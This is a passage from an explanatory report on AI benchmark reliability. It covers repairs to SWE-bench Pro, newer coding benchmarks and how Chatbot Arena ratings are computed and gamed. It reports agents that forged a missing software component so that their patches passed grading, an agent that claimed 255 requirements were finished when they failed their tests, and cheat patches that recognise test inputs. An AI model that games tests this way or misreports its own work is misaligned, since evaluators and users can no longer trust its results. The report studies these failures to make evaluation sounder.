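Dan and colleagues work at Scale AI, which created Pro, and at the AI company Reflection AI. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% of the benchmark in total. That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but it includes kinds of fault that OpenAI wasn't looking for. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or its set-up, and many of the repairs only stopped a script from running more tests than it needed. Counting only the faults that OpenAI was looking for (unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests) gives 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark, which is close to the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents found.

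When a test required something that the instructions left out, Dan and colleagues added it to the instructions and kept the test. In one task, a program had to list the apps on a Mac. If an app's name was unreadable, the test required "Sample", but a model following the instructions would report "Sample.app". The edit added an instruction to drop the ending. When an edit of this kind came from the engineers' review, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, wrote a repair from the new text alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that repair passed the hidden tests. Most tasks with weak tests were removed because nobody wrote new tests for them.

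The repaired benchmark has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Faults in the original tasks had therefore kept scores well below what the best models could do. Dan and colleagues looked more closely at 27 repaired instructions. Eighteen belonged to tasks that every system had failed before, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. The new score may still partly reflect memorization, because the solutions are still public and older than the models.

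Dan and colleagues' new harness also applies each patch to a fresh copy of the repository before running the tests. The original harness ran them in the container where the agent had worked, so anything the agent had changed there could affect the grade. When some agents couldn't download a software component that their code needed, they forged one, and their patches passed. The forged components are missing from the fresh copy, so the tests fail.

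### Newer coding benchmarks

Published solutions stay public even after a benchmark's tasks are repaired, so several newer benchmarks use tasks that have no public solution. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with one of these, DeepSWE, but by October 2026 four leading models scored within a point of each other on it.

For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) commissioned 100 tasks from engineers in the freelance network Toptal. Each engineer wrote a short change request, almost always for a public project that they knew well, and solved it without publishing the solution. Toptal has released 24 of the tasks and keeps the other 76 private.

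Every grader must give the engineer's own solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. Nearly half of the tasks also include control patches that test the grader. In 35 tasks, the grader must pass a different valid solution. In 30, it must fail a cheat, such as a patch that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected results, and in 42 it must give a lazy attempt a low score. These controls address both faults that the audits found. For example, a second valid solution to pylint-4551, written without the name `get_annotation`, would have shown that the task's tests wrongly required that name.

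The protection is incomplete, because 65 of the tasks have no alternative solution to check against. Vrdoljak and colleagues also chose the final tasks for being difficult for current models. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this favours tasks that are hard only because the grading is unfair. On the hardest task, all seven models they tested scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may just be very difficult, but an unstated requirement would also produce uniformly low scores. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check the graders.

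Unlike SWE-bench, ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria whose weights add up to 1, and a run's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. Some criteria are "blockers". If a run fails one of these, its score is capped, for example at 0.6. A few tasks also have "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests alone, and a run that fails a gate scores zero.

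Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, a gap that chance could explain. Only 26.6% of Claude's runs and 23.4% of GPT-6 Astra's earned full marks. A reader used to SWE-bench could easily mistake 67.3% for the share of tasks completed.

The difference between partial and complete success is even larger in a benchmark that imitates office work. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a brief handover note and places it in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of the requirements. The agent has to find out the rest, write the code and hand it over. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each from a different real project. The average reference solution has almost 3,000 lines of new code, and the agent gets eight hours, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026). GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of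 the tests for new behaviour and completed 8 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. No other model completed more than one.

Completion rates are low partly because failing one test means failing the whole assignment. If each assignment had ten independent requirements and the agent had a 63% chance of meeting each one, it would complete only 1% of assignments. At 79%, it would complete about 9%. Lei and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's test score to about 79% by giving it all the requirements at the start, but it completed no more assignments than before. So the failures aren't independent: the agent finishes a few easier assignments, and nearly all the others contain at least one requirement it can't meet.

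Unfair tests would produce the same pattern, since one bad test in a large set makes an assignment impossible to complete. Other evidence suggests that many of the failures are real. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. In 153 of the 450 cases where a simulated colleague asked it to wait, it didn't follow up. But a language model played the colleagues, and another model classified the agents' behaviour. Until someone audits the tests, the figure of under 8% is best treated as a lower limit on what the leading agents can complete in this setting.

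Another way to make a benchmark harder is to spread one change over several repositories. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) presents 171 such tasks and checks that changing only some of the repositories isn't enough to pass. This guards against one form of lenient grading, in which a partial fix passes. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of the tasks on its first attempt.

### Publishing the audit with the score

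OpenAI's audits came long after companies had begun to choose products by these scores. To prevent this, Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard be published without an audit trail. Whoever publishes a score would have to explain how people checked the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what protects against leaked solutions, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report separate scores for the two. The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE" benchmark without saying what the tasks were or who had checked them.

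When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it marked the model's SWE-bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation, and Anthropic did something similar for Claude Opus 4.7. But buyers can't learn from a footnote which tasks to ignore. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI described what it found in SWE-bench Verified and Pro but published no labels for individual tasks. Other researchers have to rely on public evidence. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excluded 113 Pro tasks on such evidence and used the remaining 618. OpenAI's estimate implies about 220 broken tasks, so roughly half of them may still be among the 618.

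The cost of engineers' time is a weak objection to the proposal, because it is small compared with the purchases that depend on these scores. The 23 engineers who checked the flagged tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2 took 404 hours in total, or about two hours per task. A more serious difficulty is that auditors apply different standards, as the three estimates for Verified show. An error rate alone would hide these differences, so an audit trail should also give the reviewers' reasons for each item. Readers could then apply a stricter or looser standard and recalculate the score.

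Publishing an audit can also reveal what a task's hidden tests require. If a public audit trail lists `get_annotation` as an unstated requirement of pylint-4551, any model trained on that list can pass the item. This matters little for a benchmark whose solutions are already public, but it would ruin the 76 private tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE. For private tasks, the operator could let outside engineers inspect the graders in confidence and publish only the number of faults of each kind.

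A patch can pass tests that match the task text exactly and still be one a maintainer would send back, so a buyer couldn't tell from even a complete audit trail how much of the passing code is fit to use. A company can check this by having its engineers review a sample of passing patches mixed with human-written ones, as METR did.

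## How human votes become an Elo-style rating

Researchers at the group LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena, the best-known arena, in April 2023, and it collected about 4,700 votes in its first week. It later became a company called LMArena, now called Arena, and had more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

### One comparison

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, such as a request for a packing list. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before picking a winner, declaring a tie or pressing "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes made with the names visible don't count towards the rankings, and the site draws a new pair after every vote.

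In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask users to compare answers rather than grade them because it is hard to hold so many users to one grading standard. Users' standards also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Comparisons were the steadier measure, but they don't show whether either answer was good enough to use.

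### Elo's running update

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, the launch announcement, took their rating system from chess. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, Elo's expected score for A, which is its predicted chance of winning when there are no ties, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.562, and 1/(1 + 0.562) is 0.64, so A should win 64% of the time. The expected win rate is 51% for a 10-point lead, 76% for a 200-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

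After each vote, the system moves the rating towards the result:

R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose A has 1100 points, B has 1000 and K is 32, which makes A's expected score 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), or 11.5 points, and B loses the same amount. If B wins, it gains 20.5 points and A loses 20.5, because that result was more surprising.

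The final ratings depend on the order of the votes. If two models start at 1000 and each beats the other once, their records are identical, but the model that won last finishes about 3 points ahead. The first vote moves the ratings to 1016 and 984, and the second moves each rating 17.5 points in the opposite direction.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, because those games are a better guide to their current strength. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from December of that year, argues that this suits language models less well because most of them don't change, and the site has the whole history of votes, so it doesn't need to update ratings one game at a time. LMSYS had tried to find a value of K, which sets how far one result can move a rating, that kept ratings stable but let new models climb quickly. It eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders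 and combined the results, which gave stable ratings but confidence intervals that were too wide. It then switched to the Bradley-Terry model.

### Fitting all the votes at once

Bradley-Terry uses the same curve as Elo but treats each model's strength as fixed. With strengths s_i and s_j, the chance that i beats j is

P_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

The fit chooses the strengths that make the observed votes most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, it maximises

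log L = Σ w_ij ln P_ij

Raising s_i slightly changes this sum by 1 − P_ij for every win of i over j and by −P_ij for every loss. At the maximum these changes cancel, which gives a simple condition for every model:

actual wins of i = Σ n_ij P_ij

Here n_ij is the number of votes between i and j, so the right-hand side is the number of wins the ratings predict. The equation doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

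Take three invented models with 100 votes for each pair:

| Model | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| B | 40 | – | 60 | 100 |
| C | 25 | 40 | – | 65 |

B won exactly half its votes, and A is as far above half as C is below. We can therefore set B's strength to 0, A's to s and C's to −s. A's predicted wins must equal 135:

100/(1 + e^−s) + 100/(1 + e^−2s) = 135

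Setting s = 0.4 gives 129 wins and s = 0.6 gives 141, and the solution is about 0.494. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, or 173.7, converts this to 86 points on the Elo scale. If B has 1000 points, A has 1086 and C has 914. These ratings match each model's total wins but not the result of every pairing. They predict that A beats B 62% of the time and C 73% of the time, compared with 60% and 75% in the votes.

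A rating is meaningful only relative to other ratings, since adding 500 points to all three would leave every prediction unchanged. Chatbot Arena fixed the scale by giving one model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114. The fit can also compare models that have no votes between them. If A and C had never been compared directly, it would multiply A's odds against B (1.5) by B's odds against C (1.5) and predict that A wins against C 69% of the time. An arena relies heavily on these indirect comparisons because 129 models form 8,256 pairs.

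LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. If model A beats model B 60 times, loses 20 times and ties 20 times, A's win rate is 70%, which corresponds to a lead of 147 points. Dropping the ties would raise the win rate to 75% and the lead to 191 points.

### How sure a rating is

One way to measure the uncertainty is to resample the votes. The operator draws 300 votes at random from the 300 in the table, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the ratings. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. In the example, resampling and the standard large-sample formula give nearly the same interval for A's 86-point lead over B, about 28 to 144 points. Software that LMArena later released computes intervals from a formula, which is faster than resampling. For two evenly matched models, measuring the gap to within 5 points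 takes about 18,500 votes with a winner.

The interval doesn't account for mistakes that voters tend to make. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students fact-check a sample of answers that users had already compared. Users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81.2% of cases, while the students preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. On the Elo scale, the users' votes imply a gap of 254 points, and the students' votes imply gaps of 370 and 329. The sample was small, at 160 comparisons for two pairings, but the direction makes sense because voters who overlook errors narrow the rating gap between a good model and a bad one.

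The choice of pairs also affects precision. Zheng and colleagues first paired models they expected to be evenly matched, then switched to random pairs. Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs where another vote would reduce uncertainty most. In their simulation, random choice needed 54% more votes than this method to estimate the win rates of individual pairs equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the ratings.

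According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, the site picks models for comparison mostly uniformly at random, but favours new and leading ones. Companies also test unreleased models there, so every comparison includes at least one public model. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the rankings. When Arena calculates the ratings, it gives less weight to votes on pairs it shows often, so that its choice of pairs doesn't distort the results.

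#### Why ranks are less certain

A model's rank depends on the rating gaps between it and all the other models, and these gaps are tiny at the top of the list. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly news summary in Chinese, gives Arena's overall list for the week to 6 September. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099. A model with a two-point lead is expected to win 50.3% of the time. The top ten all had at least 1492 points, so the leader would beat the tenth model only about 52% of the time.

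Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, the same rule Scale Labs uses for HLE. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends exceed its lower end. The leader, Claude Fable 5, had an interval of 1502 to 1512. Opus 4.6's interval reached 1509 and the third model was rated 1504, so both had upper ends above 1502, and the leader's spread ran from first to third or lower.

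Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena could change its top model. They deliberately picked the votes that mattered most, so random losses would do far less harm. The result mostly confirms that first and second place were nearly tied, and a buyer shouldn't choose between such models by rank.

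### One strength for every opponent

Bradley-Terry gives a model the same strength against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this assumption on 1.8 million votes and found that it fails for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes between them that had a winner, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. In Elo terms, the gap was 105 points in direct votes, rather than the implied 73.

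Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the predicted log-odds by a separate factor for each kind of pair. The best factor was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 turns a 70% prediction into 76%. Their explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so the better one wins more consistently, whereas choosing between unrelated models is more a matter of taste. The correction barely changed the leaderboard's order. But for a company deciding whether to upgrade from one version to the next, the direct votes between them are a better guide than their ratings.

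The fit also treats all votes as coming from the same mix of people and prompts. Random pairing helps when models are on the site at the same time, but models that were there at different times may have had different voters. In 2023, the March version of GPT-4 had 1201 points and the June version 1152, and LMSYS couldn't tell at first whether the model or the users had changed. LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and it still did well in about 1,000 new votes.

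The mix can also change when the site changes its rules. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since May 2026 the rankings have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons. These chats have longer, harder prompts and involve more coding. The fit now corrects for two biases that Arena found in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies.

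### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose a third of users rank three models X, Y, Z from best to worst, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y. Each user is consistent, but two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. As in rock-paper-scissors, every model beats one opponent and loses to the other.

If each pair gets the same number of votes, every model wins half the time. Bradley-Terry then gives all three 1000 points and predicts 50% for each pairing, when the real split is always 67% to 33%. More votes would narrow the intervals around 1000 but wouldn't correct the predictions. If the site showed X against Y far more often than the other pairs and didn't reweight the votes, X would come first and Y last only because of how often each pair was shown.

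Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test. One strength per model can reproduce all the win rates only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero:

ln(P_XY/P_YX) + ln(P_YZ/P_ZY) + ln(P_ZX/P_XZ) = 0

In the rock-paper-scissors example, each term is ln 2 and the sum is 2.08. Xing applied the test to 15,001 Arena votes on 32 models. The part of the results that no set of ratings could reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008), so the departure is real but small. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists a complete cycle among three weak models in early Arena data, though it also finds one model that beat every other head to head.

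Even without a cycle, the top-rated model may lose head-to-head to the second. If A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 88 to 12, then A wins 120 votes and B wins 128. B's rating is therefore about 20 points higher, although most voters prefer A to B. Xing, whose example this follows, suggests that voters' attention could cause such a pattern, since B's advantage over C may be obvious while A's advantages take careful reading to notice.

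### Ratings by topic, language and user

One model's lead over another can depend on the topic. Chiang and colleagues used a model judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. On an Elo-style scale, those win rates correspond to leads of almost 600 points and about 20 points.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate ratings by language and task to about 89,000 votes on 52 models. Across language families, the top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4 came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of this movement is probably noise, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model.

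They also report that 72% of votes with a winner are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models, and they take this as a sign that groups of users have conflicting tastes. But a 100-point rating gap would produce the same figure even if all users had the same tastes. With that gap, votes split 64 to 36, so out of every 100 votes, 36 on each side cancel, making 72 in total.

Another approach predicts a separate ranking for each prompt. According to Contrary Research, LMArena's Prompt-to-Leaderboard uses past votes to predict which model people will prefer for a given request. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) also lets a model's strength depend on the prompt. Its method approached 80% accuracy on MT-Bench comparisons when software chose which comparisons to collect, but barely beat guessing when the software collected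 them uniformly.

Model ratings tailored to individual users are harder to produce. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, so a personal rating would have to rely heavily on other people's votes. Category ratings have the same problem to a lesser degree. With a tenth of the votes, a category has intervals about three times as wide, so the ± 5 on an overall rating of 1507 would become roughly ± 16, wider than the gap between first and tenth place on the overall list.

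## What moves an arena rating besides answer quality

Every arena rating contains some luck. If a company publishes the rating of every model it tests, good and bad luck roughly balance. If it tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best rating, that rating will tend to be too high, because the top version probably benefited from good luck.

### Publishing the best of many tests

If the ten versions are identical, their ratings differ only by chance. If the errors are also roughly normal, the highest rating will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, compared with 0.56 for two versions and 2.25 for fifty. Against equally strong opponents, a model's rating has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000. The best of ten identical versions will therefore be rated about 10 points too high on average, and the best of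 fifty about 14.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated which companies could choose their scores this way on Chatbot Arena. The public records left out unreleased models, so they combined records of about two million votes with 5,864 comparisons they collected in early 2025. In these comparisons they asked the anonymous models to identify themselves, which also kept the votes out of the rankings. They found 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from university labs. A separate leaderboard for images had 16 more from Meta.

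These counts are approximate because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong, and Singh and colleagues couldn't identify another 14 private models. They also couldn't see the private ratings, so although Meta had many chances to pick a lucky score, outsiders can't tell how many points it gained.

To test the effect directly, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies were rated 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were rated 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them.

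### The arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. But a company that publishes only the higher of two such ratings benefits from this noise.

The larger disagreement is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

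Most of this difference arises because Singh and colleagues' larger figures assume that the versions differ in strength. For 50 identical versions, their own formula gives 17.7 points, not far from LMArena's 11. If the true ratings of 50 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the version with the highest measured rating will score about 47 points above the average version, of which about 43 points are real and 4 are luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, distinguishes real differences from luck and argues that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

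The argument works if winning arena votes is the same as being a better model. But a competitor that enters only one version could still rank lower, even if its models are better on average.

An 11-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%, which is too close to even for users to notice. It could still reorder the top ten, which were within 15 points of each other in early September 2026. LMArena adds that the bias shrinks as new votes arrive, because those votes weren't used to choose the version. If the 3,000 test votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new votes reduce an 11-point excess to about 7, and 24,000 reduce it to about 1. The bias is therefore largest at launch, when companies advertise their ratings and journalists write about them.

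LMArena doesn't dispute the number of private models. It says that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that large companies submit more models because they develop more. It adds that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere submitted private models for Singh and colleagues' experiments and, by their account, had never done so before.

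The rules changed soon afterwards. A policy dated 27 May (LMArena, 2025) lets every company test several versions. If a company tests more than ten in parallel, LMArena labels the published rating "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label, although picking the best of ten identical versions inflates the rating by only about 4 points less than picking the best of fifty. LMArena did not adopt the two strictest recommendations, to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions tested at once, for example at three.

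### Who gets the votes and prompts

Companies can also use arena data to improve their models. A company that runs its own model for the arena receives every prompt the site sends that model, and under LMArena's policy it can also receive up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

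LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% it had seen in the paper. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models alone at 8.9%. Adding open-weight models brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

They also report the largest share of a day's sampled comparisons in which any one model from a company appeared. It was 34% for both Google and OpenAI and 3.3% for the start-up Reka, based on 100 to 200 comparisons a day. A company with many models has more chances of an unusually high day, so these figures exaggerate the difference, just as the best of many ratings is too high. Some of the difference was deliberate, since under its May 2025 policy, LMArena shows new models five times as often as ordinary ones and the ten highest-rated models three times as often. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. The companies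 that make those models get more data as a result.

To test whether the data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training examples. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also used MMLU to check general knowledge.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
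|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena objects that testing a model on a fixed set of prompts with a model judge isn't the same as testing it in the arena. That is a fair limit on the result, because no person voted in the experiment. The experiment does show that arena data can greatly improve a model's answers to arena prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. Singh and colleagues also call the gain specific to the arena, because MMLU accuracy didn't rise. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since a multiple-choice exam wouldn't detect clearer or more helpful conversation.

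Past data is more useful when prompts repeat. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January 2025. That share is small, so a company would gain more from learning what kinds of things people ask than from memorising answers.

### Separating style from the rest

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, as model judges also do. To separate this preference from a model's strength, LMArena adds style to the Bradley-Terry model. In simplified form, with only length included, the chance that model i beats model j becomes

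P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j + γx))

Here x measures how much longer i's answer was, and γ measures how strongly length affects votes. Similar terms cover formatting. The fit estimates γ together with the models' strengths and uses the same value of γ for every model.

Some invented figures show how the fit separates length from strength. Model A usually writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of their comparisons, a lead of 70 points. When their answers are equally long, A wins only 52%, so its controlled rating is 14 points above B's. The style term accounts for the other 56 points. The fit uses all pairs of models, so it can estimate γ even if A's answers are always longer than B's. The controlled gap between A and B then relies on the assumption that length affects votes for A as it affects votes for other models.

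LMArena first published this analysis in August 2024 and reported that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. The ranking code it later released includes an example that calculates the style-controlled leaderboard.

The correction can remove something that users rightly value. A longer answer may be better because it includes a missing step or a warning, and a numbered list is easier to follow while cooking. The regression measures only how votes change with length, so it can't separate a preference for length from a preference for what the extra words contain. A model whose answers are longer because they are more thorough therefore loses some credit for that thoroughness. Headings also suit a manual better than a letter of condolence, but a single γ applies the same correction to every request.

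The correction can also miss much of a model's style. A regression on length and formatting has no terms for flattery, humour or a confident tone, so their effects remain in the model's estimated strength.

Which rating to use depends on whether the user can change the style. The style-controlled rating is more useful for a company that will tell the model to answer in three plain sentences, since those instructions will override the model's default style. The ordinary rating is the better guide for someone who will read the answers in that default style.

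### Llama 4 in April 2025

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and gave its arena rating as 1417 in the announcement. That rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable model was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the result didn't apply to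 the freely available model. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven results elsewhere on early problems with the software running the models.

Luck from private testing probably explains little of the fall. The best of 27 identical versions would be rated about 13 points too high after 3,000 votes each, and neither side's evidence suggests that this is enough to lift a model 30 places. Length and formatting also explain only part of it, because the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth with style control, still far above 32nd. The rest could come from style that the correction misses, such as the emoticons and chatty tone, or from better content. The ranks alone don't show how much each contributed.

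The votes for the experimental version were genuine, so more votes or narrower intervals would not have corrected the mistake. A buyer who chose Maverick because of its rating got a model those voters had never seen. An auditor should check that the name and version on the leaderboard exactly match the model under review. The system prompt, the standing instructions a company puts before the user's text, should also match, because the May 2025 policy lets companies recommend a system prompt for the arena.

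The current rules address this problem. Arena (2026) requires the maker of an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The public must get access within two weeks of the score's release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of Arena's policy, also requires companies to give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days. Enforcing the requirement that the models be identical relies on someone noticing a difference, which is easier with downloadable weights than with a model that runs only on its maker's computers.

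### What voters ask and what they can check

The people who vote on LMArena may not represent the wider population of users, although LMArena said in its 2025 policy that it believed an open website would attract people who do. Singh and colleagues report that the site attracts many software developers and that its prompts include puzzles such as counting the letters in "strawberry". In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most long documents. A law firm that wants a model to review contracts will therefore learn little from the overall rating.

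The mix of prompts also changes. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that leaves the site keeps a rating based on the old mix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, removing one of four models halfway through changed the order of the others. The simulated models' strengths reversed sharply between tasks, so the effect on the real site is probably smaller. Since June 2025, LMArena has kept a public list of retired models.

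Voters can easily judge whether a joke is funny or a packing list suits their holiday, but they may be unable to tell whether a proof is valid or a dose is safe. Suppose model A always answers hard questions correctly, model B always answers them wrongly, and only 20% of voters can tell. If the other voters split evenly, A wins 60% of the votes, which gives it a lead of only 70 rating points. If 62.5% of the other voters prefer the look of B's answers, the two models tie.

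These figures are invented, but Chiang and colleagues' fact-checking test showed a similar pattern, with graduate students preferring the stronger model more often than ordinary voters did. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests. That seems about right for hard factual questions, but it is too harsh for requests where the user's satisfaction is most of what matters, such as rewriting an email.

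TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* mentions that Arena also has expert leaderboards for legal and medical uses. These should reduce the problem if the voters know the field and take time to check the answers, but even a good doctor may miss an invented reference after a quick read.

### False votes

Some voters may not be trying to pick the better answer. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that people can recognise which model wrote an anonymous answer and vote for or against it at low cost. If two models are nearly tied, a small share of false votes could swap their ranks. Lifting a weak model to the top would take many more false votes, which the arena's defences would be more likely to catch. These defences include daily limits on votes from one internet address, checks for automated traffic, and software that detects suspicious voting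 patterns. LMArena also delays publishing ratings so its staff can deal with problems by hand.

Singh and colleagues did not look for cases of manipulation, but they warn that the arena tells companies when it starts testing their models and under which aliases, which could make cheating easier. Outsiders can't fully check for manipulation because LMArena removes suspicious votes before publishing its data.

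### Model makers as customers

Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. LMArena (2026) announced that $150 million funding round in January. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June the paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. That was more than three times the January rate, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), which covers an October round at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

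The founders call their answer to this conflict of interest "structural neutrality", according to TechCrunch. None of the evidence here shows that a customer has bought a higher rank. The more realistic concern is that a company that depends on these customers will be slow to adopt rules they dislike, such as publishing every private score. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, the operators called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. They may well believe this, and the position also suits their largest customers.

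Arena's newer products don't all depend on votes, so a reader can't assume that a number on the site comes from human preferences without checking how Arena produced it. With the October funding, Arena released an "Alignment Index" that is supposed to measure how AI departs from human values in real use. It also runs Agent Arena, which includes a score for how reliably agents use a computer's command line. Since 12 October 2026, Arena has used a model judge to decide which commands failed, because its earlier rules sometimes mistook correct tests and empty searches for failures.

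Since July 2025, LMArena's policy has been to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names. Outsiders can check the ratings by recalculating them from these votes with the released code. The published data doesn't show how many private versions a company tested or what ratings those versions received.

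## Language models as judges

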